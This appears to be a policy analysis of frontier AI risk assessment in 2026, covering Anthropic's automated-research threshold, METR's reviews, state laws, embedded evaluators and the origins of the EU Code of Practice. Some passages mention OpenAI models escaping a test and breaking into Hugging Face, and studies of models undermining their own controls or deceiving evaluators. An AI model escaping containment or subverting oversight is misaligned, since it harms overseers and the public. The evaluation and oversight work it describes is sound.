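More public evidence appeared in 2026 about Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research than about any other threshold. The threshold addresses the worry that models could improve AI so quickly that new dangers would appear before anyone had prepared for them. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which means that AI progress has doubled in speed, or that Anthropic expects it to, with automation plausibly a major reason. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further.

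Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit three times as useful. Their effective computing power then grows ninefold. At double speed it would grow ninefold twice in a year, or 81-fold in total.

In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold as the policy then defined it. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating.

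Anthropic changed the definition twice before the next report. In April it clarified that the speed of progress had to double, since doubling researchers' productivity might speed up progress by less. In July it excluded cases where AI tools only keep progress steady, even if progress would have slowed to half that speed without them, because a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect runaway progress. This exclusion fits the threshold's purpose but makes the threshold harder to cross.

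The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. If that factor is on the same scale as the example above, effective computing power would grow about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, a difference far too small to measure reliably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

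METR (2026) tested the next major model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did well on a test of training a small language model quickly and cheaply. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In its system card of 9 November, Anthropic reached a similar view on whether the model could replace its researchers, and said it had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed, and accused the company of gaslighting its readers on the subject in a section heading of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

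The next day, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. Anthropic said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both documents can be correct, because the system card was about one model and the prospectus was about where the research was heading. But Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so anyone following only the safety documents could have missed the statement.

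Using expectations helps because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, but outsiders cannot check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not follow much of the reasoning. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) still concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

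Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The policy lists projects that the company will carry out, including ambitious research on security and a system for logging and analysing all critical AI development to spot suspicious behaviour by employees or models. The industry recommendations go further, calling for protection of model weights against most hacking by leading states. If a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, outside experts must also review the report in full. But the policy defines such a model as one that crosses this threshold, and the November finding concerned the expected pace of research, so it is unclear which model, if any, now counts. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

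### What US state laws require

GovAI describes developers' safety frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The two state laws require developers to publish a framework but let them decide most of its contents.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any major change within 30 days. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days,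 and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to large developers with over $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

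Unlike voluntary frameworks, these laws can penalize companies for breaking some of their promises. But companies can keep their legal documents separate from their broader policies. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the risks it considers most important, while legal definitions may set different limits. California's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries, for example, is far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Separate documents also let a company make an ambitious promise in one and a narrower, enforceable promise in the other.

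Illinois's audits could reveal whether a company skipped tests or ignored their results. They would be less useful for detecting a weak framework if the auditor only checked whether the company followed it. A company that set its threshold for biological risk too high could then pass by following its own procedure.

### Who should set the thresholds?

Critics object that a company can change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued, perhaps correctly, that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees, but it made the change eight days before it first applied the standard to a model.

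Anthropic narrowed its definition of the automated research threshold in July, but in November it declared the threshold met based on forecasts, when it could have waited for firmer evidence. This makes the changes harder to interpret as an attempt to avoid the threshold. By November, however, meeting it had fewer consequences, because nine months earlier Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

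AI companies argue that nobody yet knows enough to set fixed thresholds, and Anthropic's experience with its first policy supports this view. The policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards, but a year later Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had chosen was not dangerous enough to need them. The policy also called for a buffer so that tests would give a warning well before a model reached a threshold, but Anthropic then found that its methods could not predict how large the buffer should be. If a law had fixed either rule in 2023, companies would have had to spend effort on the wrong tests.

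This is a good argument for revising thresholds, but not for giving the company under assessment the final say. An outside body could approve each change after reading the evidence, including the parts the public cannot see. Anthropic accepts much of this, writing in its policy that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, calls for laws requiring risk assessment, testing and auditing.

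## Which parts of the older procedure reappear in the newer ones?

In all five procedures, an organisation examines its own system or model and records its findings, normally before deployment. Most also require the organisation to repeat the work later, and three sort systems or models into levels with different duties. Only the AI Now proposal let the public comment on and challenge an assessment. Developers' safety frameworks vary, so the last column of the table gives their usual features.

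| | AI Now proposal | Canada | Article 27 | Code of Practice | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agency plans to use an automated decision system | A department automates all or part of an administrative decision | Certain deployers want to use a high-risk system | A signatory has a model with systemic risk | A company develops a more capable model |
| Object | The system and the people and practices around it | The system in one decision process | One use and its effects on rights | The model's abilities, tendencies and safeguards | The model's dangerous abilities and safeguards |
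| Assessor | The agency | The department | The deployer | The provider | The developer |
| Timing | Before the agency commits itself | At the start of design and before launch | Before first use | During development, and in full before release | During development and around release |
| Basis for levels | No levels | Points for answers | No levels | Tiers the company defines, partly by ability | Thresholds the company defines |
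| Duties at each level | The same steps for every system | Notice, expert review, human decision and approval, set by the government | The same six parts for every use | Safeguards the company sets for each tier | Safeguards the company sets for each threshold |
| Outside review | Researchers, some of them suggested by communities | One expert at Levels II and III, two at Level IV | None | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Varies |
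| What the public sees | All four documents | Answers, score, and the expert review or a summary | A summary from most public bodies | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework, and reports of varying detail |
| Comment and challenge | Both | Neither, though people can contest their own decisions | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Renewal | Perhaps every two years | On a schedule and after changes | When the deployer considers a part out of date | After major changes, and every six months for the most capable models | Varies, from three months upwards |
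| Who can stop the project | An oversight body or a court | At higher levels, the department's head or the Treasury Board | Nobody, under Article 27 itself | The company, or the Commission under the AI Act | The company's leaders |

### The parts that recur

Self-assessment is the most widely shared part, but its timing differs. A deployer under Article 27 can wait until just before first use, because a welfare system does not harm claimants while it is on a test server. A frontier model can do damage much earlier, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The Code therefore requires lighter tests during development as well as a full assessment before release.

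The reasons for repeating an assessment differ too. A Canadian system may need reassessment because the people applying for a benefit have changed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many clients, work in fast-changing conditions or sit at Level III or IV. A frontier model can become more dangerous after release because somebody connects it to new tools or gives it more computing power for each answer, and under the Code either change can require a new report. The renewal AI Now proposed would also have reopened the periods for comment and challenge, whereas an updated Model Report goes to the AI Office.

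The newer procedures use graded levels, as Canada's does and AI Now's did not. The Canadian government wrote both the questions and the duties, so Level III has the same consequences in every department and anyone can compare two scores. Under the Code, each company defines its own tiers and chooses the safeguards for each, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks is stricter than Google DeepMind's critical level.

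### Scoring a use and measuring a model

Suppose a welfare office uses a chatbot built on a general-purpose model to direct people to the right government web page. The Government of Canada lists such chatbots among the systems that need no assessment. If the office then uses the same model to recommend which claims to refuse, it must complete the questionnaire, and the questions about people's rights, health and income will add points. The model's tier under the Code stays the same because the model has not changed.

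If the vendor replaces the model with a much more capable one, the claimants, the records and the decision stay the same. The Canadian score may barely change, because the questions about the system and its algorithm carry only 32 of the 169 risk points. Under the Code, the new model might reach a higher tier for cyber offence and need stronger safeguards before anyone could buy it.

Where Canada's assessment produces a single total, the Code requires companies to judge each systemic risk as well as the overall risk, so a company can't use a good result on manipulation to excuse a bad one on biological weapons.

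The Code takes some account of context. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists a model's access to tools, its number of users and the level of human oversight among the possible sources of risk. But a provider has to predict these conditions for products that other companies have not yet built, while a Canadian department can examine the product it is about to use.

Both procedures show how far a favourable result depends on safeguards. Canadian departments publish their risk points and mitigation points separately. In a Model Report, the company must compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. The AI Office needs this comparison to know what risk would remain if the safeguards failed.

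### When nobody knows the answer

In Canada, an official who does not know the answer to a question must generally choose the option with the lowest score. A department that knows too little about a system can therefore rate it Level II instead of Level III, and a person then no longer has to make the final decision.

Under the Code, missing knowledge counts against releasing a model, because the company must allow for it in its safety margin. In setting that margin, the company should consider how accurate similar assessments have been. If it cannot find qualified outside evaluators, it must treat their absence as a further source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. However, a company could choose a small margin and hope that the AI Office accepts it.

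The AI Now proposal had no explicit rule for unknowns, but it required agencies to explain why their systems would benefit the affected communities on balance. A gap in the evidence would have weakened that explanation, and anyone could have pointed out the gap. Article 27 requires no such explanation, so a deployer that knows little about a system's risks can report little.

Canada and the Code differ partly because they deal with different kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can be sure how a new model will behave once millions of people use it, and a safety margin is a sensible response to doubt that more work cannot remove. A Canadian official, however, can often find out what is unknown, for example whether the training data left out rural applicants. Under the present rule, the department can benefit from not checking, whereas a rule that assumed the worst would give it a reason to check.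 The present rule is easier to defend in the first assessment, when design has barely begun. By the second assessment, just before launch, the department should know its system well enough for the stricter rule to be fair.

### Who can read the assessment

Reisman and colleagues' first policy goal for their procedure was to respect the public's right to know which systems affect people's lives. They also expected a published list of systems to help journalists and researchers request the right records, because outsiders often had to guess what an agency was using. Of the later procedures, Canada's comes closest to this standard, since anyone can read a department's answers.

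Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full Model Report, with only the redactions that national security law requires, but the public may get much less. A company must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It does not have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

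Under this wording, publication is only a means of managing risk. A company might decide that telling the public about a model's biological abilities would not help prevent an attack, and so publish no summary. The public would have no right under the Code to know how much risk the company had accepted on other people's behalf. In practice, leading developers publish a good deal more than the Code requires, and California's law requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

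The AI Office learns far more about a model than a resident would have learned about a city's software under AI Now's procedure. It sees evaluation results and sample outputs, and can ask for more samples. Its staff may catch errors that a public comment period would miss, if they have the time and skill to examine this material. Few other people are in a position to notice errors that the staff overlook.

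### Who can comment or object

AI Now wanted agencies to consult affected communities early, take public comments on the documents and then be open to challenge. Canada's questionnaire gives points for consultation but does not require departments to consult the public. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends including people from affected groups in the expert review at Levels II to IV "where possible". It also encourages departments to publish a response to the review explaining why they rejected any recommendations. This advice does not cover responses to anyone else.

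The Code's preamble recognises the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives of civil society". The Code itself gives community consultations as one example of how a company might gather information before testing, and regular talks with affected people as one example of how it might monitor a model after release, but the company can use other methods instead. Its framework must describe whether and how outsiders' views influence the decision to go ahead, but the company can comply by stating that they have no influence.

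The Code provides no formal way to contest a Model Report. The AI Act lets companies that build products on a model complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. Other people can complain to national authorities about breaches of the Act, but those authorities do not supervise the models.

The people who gain protection are mostly insiders. The Code lists as signs of a healthy approach to risk that a company reminds its staff of its whistleblower policy every year and does not punish anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. An engineer who thinks a test was badly run therefore has a clearer route to the regulator than a patient whose hospital criminals could attack with the model's help.

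### Outside evaluators under the Code

The Code's requirement for independent evaluators is the closest match to AI Now's plan for researchers. Before release, qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model for each systemic risk. A company can go ahead without them if it searched for them early, such as through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. After release, the company must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. They must also get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the text in which the model reasons before answering.

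To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the company for its finances, operations or management, but the company still chooses the evaluators. It must publish its criteria for selecting those who evaluate the model after release, and explain to the AI Office why it chose those who tested it before release. The Code has no counterpart to AI Now's public log of who received access, and it gives communities no right to suggest researchers or help frame the questions.

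The Code protects evaluators in ways that the AI Now proposal did not spell out. A signatory must not take legal or technical action against evaluators who have access to a model after its release because of their tests or findings, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It also must not train its models on their tests without permission, because a model could then learn to pass a test without becoming safer.

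Evaluators with post-release access must follow the company's procedure for disclosing weaknesses responsibly. The Code normally lets the company delay or block publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It allows a longer delay only when exceptionally necessary, for example if publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Reisman and colleagues also accepted a delay before researchers published, but they set no maximum.

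Six weeks can still be a large part of a model's time as the latest version. Anthropic's September 2026 models had successors by 9 November. The limit also does not cover evaluators who test a model before release, and their contracts may restrict what they can publish. The company must include any available reports from these evaluators in its Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

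### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who test only the model also learn little about how well a company monitors it or responds when it misbehaves.

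METR had already tried a broader approach in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Anthropic supplied the six-member team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto publication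 of METR's conclusions but can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with the biological-risk specialist SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

Three weeks later, redactions forced METR to publish its assessment of AI research at Anthropic without most of its best evidence. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see where the public argument was incomplete, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

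OpenAI announced a more limited arrangement on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which studies their inner workings). Each has an agreed task and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The arrangement also has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

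The tasks vary in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

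Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme fell short of the pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI instead presented the programme as meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the programme met the Accord's weaker terms.

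Anthropic compared its METR team to the government examiners who work inside large banks. These examiners' reports are normally confidential, but the government can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can publish its conclusions but cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made this objection in September, before the team had started, and added that METR had too few staff and was not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

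The criticism about authority is right, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement. The criticism about independence is harder to settle. Reisman and colleagues had the same worry about in-house auditors in 2018, and sharing an office with the people under review will do little to reduce it. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, for example when it found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support one of its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of that report and on answers to more than two dozen questions, so its criticism did not result from too little information.

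Access alone does not guarantee a useful assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies give their findings little weight. Apollo wants companies to state specific safety claims in advance so that evaluators can try to disprove them. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

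### Have affected people lost their place?

None of these evaluators represents the people whom a model might harm, and the companies and the evaluators agreed the terms between themselves.

One argument for restoring a public role is that affected people know things that assessors miss. The residents of Corpus Christi understood what a new highway would do to their neighbourhood better than the officials who assessed it. Another is that the people exposed to a risk should have a say in whether it is accepted. In the earlier example of cyberattacks on hospitals, the company could release its model if testers got past the safeguards in no more than 5 per cent of attempts. Patients would bear the consequences of that choice, but the Code gives neither them nor the hospitals a right to argue for a stricter limit, such as 1 per cent.

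Companies reply that publishing full assessments could do harm. A full report on biological risks might reveal which steps in making a pathogen the model helps with most, and a report on safeguards might show how testers got past them. Anthropic gives this as one reason for relying on evaluators who can see the evidence and then publish their reasoning. The people affected by a frontier model are also harder to consult than the parents in a school district, because a pandemic or a large cyberattack could harm almost anyone.

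The danger of helping attackers is a strong reason to withhold technical details, but it does not justify keeping a whole assessment secret. Canada faces a smaller version of this problem with national security systems, and its government notes that departments can sometimes publish even these assessments because the questionnaire avoids sensitive information. An AI company could similarly publish its tiers, the level of risk it accepts and the size of its safety margin while withholding the test questions and successful attacks.

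Commercial secrecy is a separate reason for redaction, although it can overlap with safety. Someone who fears a race between AI companies may see Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment as a safety measure, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Readers cannot tell which reason mattered more for any particular redaction.

A right of challenge would not require full publication, since a court or regulator can hear sensitive evidence in private. Elected officials can also set limits without seeing every technical detail. Reisman and colleagues cited a 2016 law in Santa Clara County, California, that requires the county's elected board to approve new surveillance technology before anyone uses it, even though police often have reasons to keep their methods secret. A public body could similarly decide how much risk of a cyberattack is acceptable and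 leave specialists to judge whether a model stays within that limit.

The case for secrecy is weaker for harmful manipulation than for biological weapons, because people can describe how a chatbot pressured or misled them without helping anyone carry out an attack. The Code requires companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but doesn't require them to consult people who have experienced it.

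## Did frontier risk assessment descend from algorithmic impact assessment?

The Canadian questionnaire and the EU's Code of Practice both have an organisation study its own system in advance and assign it a level. This similarity could have arisen in three ways. The designers of frontier risk assessment may have borrowed from algorithmic impact assessment. The designers of both kinds of assessment may have drawn on the same older methods, chiefly environmental assessment and the general risk management that companies already practised. Or frontier assessment may have developed independently, out of laboratory biosafety, safety engineering and tests for dangerous abilities.

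A citation in a founding document shows that its authors knew an earlier work and thought it relevant. Someone who worked on both kinds of assessment had the opportunity to carry ideas across, but that doesn't prove they did. Stated motives also help, though people tend to name predecessors that make their own work look good. Copied wording is the best evidence of influence, especially if it repeats a mistake. Failure to mention an earlier work is weaker evidence that it had no influence, especially in company policies, which seldom have a reference list.

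### Biosafety levels and the first scaling policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic described its "AI Safety Levels" as "modeled loosely" on the US government's four biosafety levels, the standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. At the first level, staff work on an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. At the fourth, which covers viruses such as Ebola, they use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. The precautions depend on how dangerous the organism is, and a laboratory that lacks them may not handle it.

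Anthropic applied the same rule to models. It would pause training or delay release if a model's abilities called for protections that the company did not yet have. It also borrowed the word "containment" for measures against the theft or escape of a model. Anthropic acknowledged an important difference. Scientists can already study the most dangerous pathogens, but nobody had yet built the systems that the higher AI levels were meant for. Anthropic therefore left the fourth level undefined and promised to define it before training a model at the third.

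Canada's directive also has four levels with increasing duties, and it is four years older than Anthropic's levels. But Canada's levels depend mostly on points for a system's data and its effects on people, while Anthropic's depended on what a model could do. Since Anthropic named a different source that fits better, the shared use of levels is poor evidence that it borrowed from Canada.

The policy credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, the testing team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic said such policies were needed because a new model may turn out to have a dangerous ability that nobody planned. A company therefore has to keep checking for such abilities and know in advance what it will do if it finds one. AI Now had started from a different problem, which was that public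 agencies were using software that the people affected could not see or question.

Anthropic's document mentions neither algorithmic nor environmental impact assessment. It describes the commitments as in the spirit of "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US, but doesn't name any. The European Parliament had added the fundamental rights impact assessment to its version of the AI Act three months earlier. That assessment may have influenced Anthropic's policy indirectly, but nothing in the policy resembles it closely enough to suggest that it did. This evidence covers only Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks later and may have had other sources.

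### What the 2023 evaluation paper cites

Four months before Anthropic's policy, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described much of the procedure that the safety frameworks later adopted. Developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities and for any tendency to use them, then use the results to inform decisions about training, release and security. The paper's 21 authors included Christiano and staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is a good place to look for ideas that these companies shared.

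Shevlane and colleagues cite about fifty works, none of which is an algorithmic impact assessment. For the step that turns test results into a risk assessment, they cite a 2022 hazard analysis of code-generating AI models by Heidy Khlaaf and others. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the conditions in which a system could cause harm and work out how each might arise. They rate the severity and likelihood of each hazard, then change the design or add safeguards, starting with the worst. One hazard of a code-generating model is that a novice trusts insecure code and puts it into a working product.

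The paper also cites a study of how safety engineering from fields like aviation might apply to machine learning, but only to support the point that testing before release takes time. The hazard analysis is stronger evidence that frontier risk assessment descended from engineering, because it appears at a central step of the procedure.

Shevlane and colleagues also knew about the older approach. They noted that many proposals, such as the draft AI Act with its list of high-risk applications, concentrated on the setting in which people use AI. But a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities, they argued, could be a threat even in a setting that seemed harmless. They wanted tools for judging both the model and the setting, and wrote about the model because they thought that part was missing. They therefore presented their method as filling a gap in use-based assessment rather than as an adaptation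 of it.

The paper does acknowledge the influence of research on bias. Developers already measured gender and racial bias in models, and the paper proposes "extending this toolbox" to extreme risks. It also expresses the hope that research on dangerous behaviour will grow as fairness research did, after early findings of bias drew people into the field. The practice of testing a model before release therefore draws partly on the concerns behind algorithmic impact assessment, even if the assessment procedure does not.

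### Audits and model cards

Shevlane and colleagues also cite work close to algorithmic impact assessment, including three works led by Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability. They cite the first, from 2020, when they suggest a safety team that reports directly to a company's leaders. That paper's procedure for internal audits includes a social impact assessment, a method that developed alongside environmental impact assessment, and an engineering technique for tracing how parts of a system can fail. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, cites the same paper, the AI Now proposal and a 1995 article on environmental assessment. By 2023, people writing about impact assessment and people writing about dangerous models were reading at least some of the same work.

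Andrew Selbst, the legal scholar who proposed algorithmic impact statements in 2017, co-wrote another of the three, which is about AI that does not work as promised. Shevlane and colleagues cite it while listing what their paper leaves out, including the harm a model does by performing an important task badly, such as wrongly refusing a welfare claim. Their citation nearest to the founders of algorithmic impact assessment therefore concerns a kind of harm that their paper does not cover.

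The model card is the clearest borrowing from the older research. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Raji and others proposed it in 2018 as a short document describing a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Anthropic's first policy promised to publish model cards, under that name, for significant new models. Shevlane and colleagues cite the 2018 proposal when suggesting that developers share risk assessments before release "for comment and critique". The long system cards that now accompany major models continue the practice.

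A model card is not an impact assessment, however, because the developer writes it about a model that may have thousands of uses, with no particular decision or affected community to examine. Frontier developers' use of model cards shows that they borrowed from research on algorithmic accountability, a wider field that includes algorithmic impact assessment.

### The people who drafted the Code

Several leaders of the Code's working groups had written about accountability before they drafted its safety chapter. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group on governance, co-wrote the 2023 evaluation paper. In 2020 they contributed, with Khlaaf and many others, to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which recommended outside audits, adversarial testing, rewards for finding bias and safety flaws, and sharing information about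 incidents. Those recommendations are obvious forerunners of the Code's provisions on outside evaluators and incident reports.

Other drafters had worked on subjects closer to those of the older assessments. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of Bengio's group, co-wrote a 2023 paper that built on research into algorithmic harm in areas such as policing and health care to examine what would happen as systems acted more independently. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, had published a study with Dasha Pruss in 2024 on how people in Chicago used evidence of bias in a predictive policing tool. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the governance group, had spent years arguing for democratic control of technology companies, first as a member of the European Parliament.

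These people could have brought ideas from one field into the other, but none of them is known to have credited algorithmic impact assessment with any part of the Code. The parts they had previously recommended, such as audits and incident reporting, have long histories in finance and aviation.

### A list that reached the AI Act

The AI Act's description of systemic risks includes wording copied from earlier documents. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble, explains which systemic risks lawmakers had in mind. It credits unnamed "international approaches" with identifying a long list of dangers. Much of that list matches the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023. The G7 had in turn reused phrases from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and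 Trustworthy AI* (2023), the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made that July.

| Text | On weapons | On models that copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" |
| G7 code, October 2023 | "development, design acquisition, or use" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" |
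| Recital 110, 2024 | "development, design acquisition, or use" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" |

The comma after "design" is missing from both the G7 version and the AI Act. Both later texts also describe a chain reaction that could affect "an entire domain activity", an odd phrase that two groups of drafters are unlikely to have invented separately. The wording was already in the draft of the Act that EU ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, three months after the G7 published its code. The European Commission had taken part in the G7 process, which would explain the copying.

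Recital 114 covers the duties that follow from these risks. It mentions internal or independent external testing, accountability and governance processes, and appropriate measures throughout a model's life, all of which also have close counterparts in the G7 code. Neither recital refers to algorithmic impact assessment.

The company commitments also connect the law to the safety frameworks, because Anthropic noted in its first policy that many of its existing safeguards overlapped with the commitments. The origin of the White House list is less clear. Before GPT-4 and Claude were released, ARC Evals tested whether they could spread by themselves, and an item about self-replication appeared in the commitments a few months later. The timing suggests that the tests could have influenced the list, but the commitments don't give a source for it.

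### The Digital Services Act as a bridge

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the AI Act's term "systemic risk" to finance, where economists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, partly by studying the bank runs of the 1930s. If one bank fails, others that lent to it may fail too, and frightened depositors may pull their money out of sound banks. Checking each bank separately can miss this danger because it lies in the connections between them. The term entered policy with the 1990 Lamfalussy Report on payments between banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a 2010 EU regulation defined it as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the wider economy.

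The EU then applied the term to online platforms. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment covers illegal content, fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, elections and public security, and health and the protection of minors. A video platform planning a new recommendation system for teenagers, for example, would have to consider how it might affect their health and change the design if necessary. An independent auditor then checks the work.

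This makes the law the most plausible link between the two traditions. Its list of rights resembles what an assessor would consider under Article 27 of the AI Act, and its requirement that large companies assess themselves under the Commission's supervision resembles Article 55. ECNL and Access Now (2023), two civil society organisations, called the law's Article 34 process for assessing rights a "fundamental rights impact assessment". An analysis in Verfassungsblog (2022) had likewise described the law as following the usual human rights approach of assessing risks in advance. But these are outsiders' descriptions, and the law itself uses the term "risk assessment". Its concern for rights may come from the EU's Charter and earlier human rights practice.

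The link from the platform law to the AI Act is firmer. Platforms must assess "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on rights, and recital 110 of the AI Act refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and democratic processes. The recital also includes the dissemination of illegal content, a risk that fits a social network more naturally than a model, since a model distributes nothing until somebody builds a service around it. Recital 118 connects the two laws directly. Hacker and colleagues explain that when a very large platform has a model built into it, risk management under the platform law is presumed to satisfy the AI Act as well, unless significant risks appear that the platform law does not cover.

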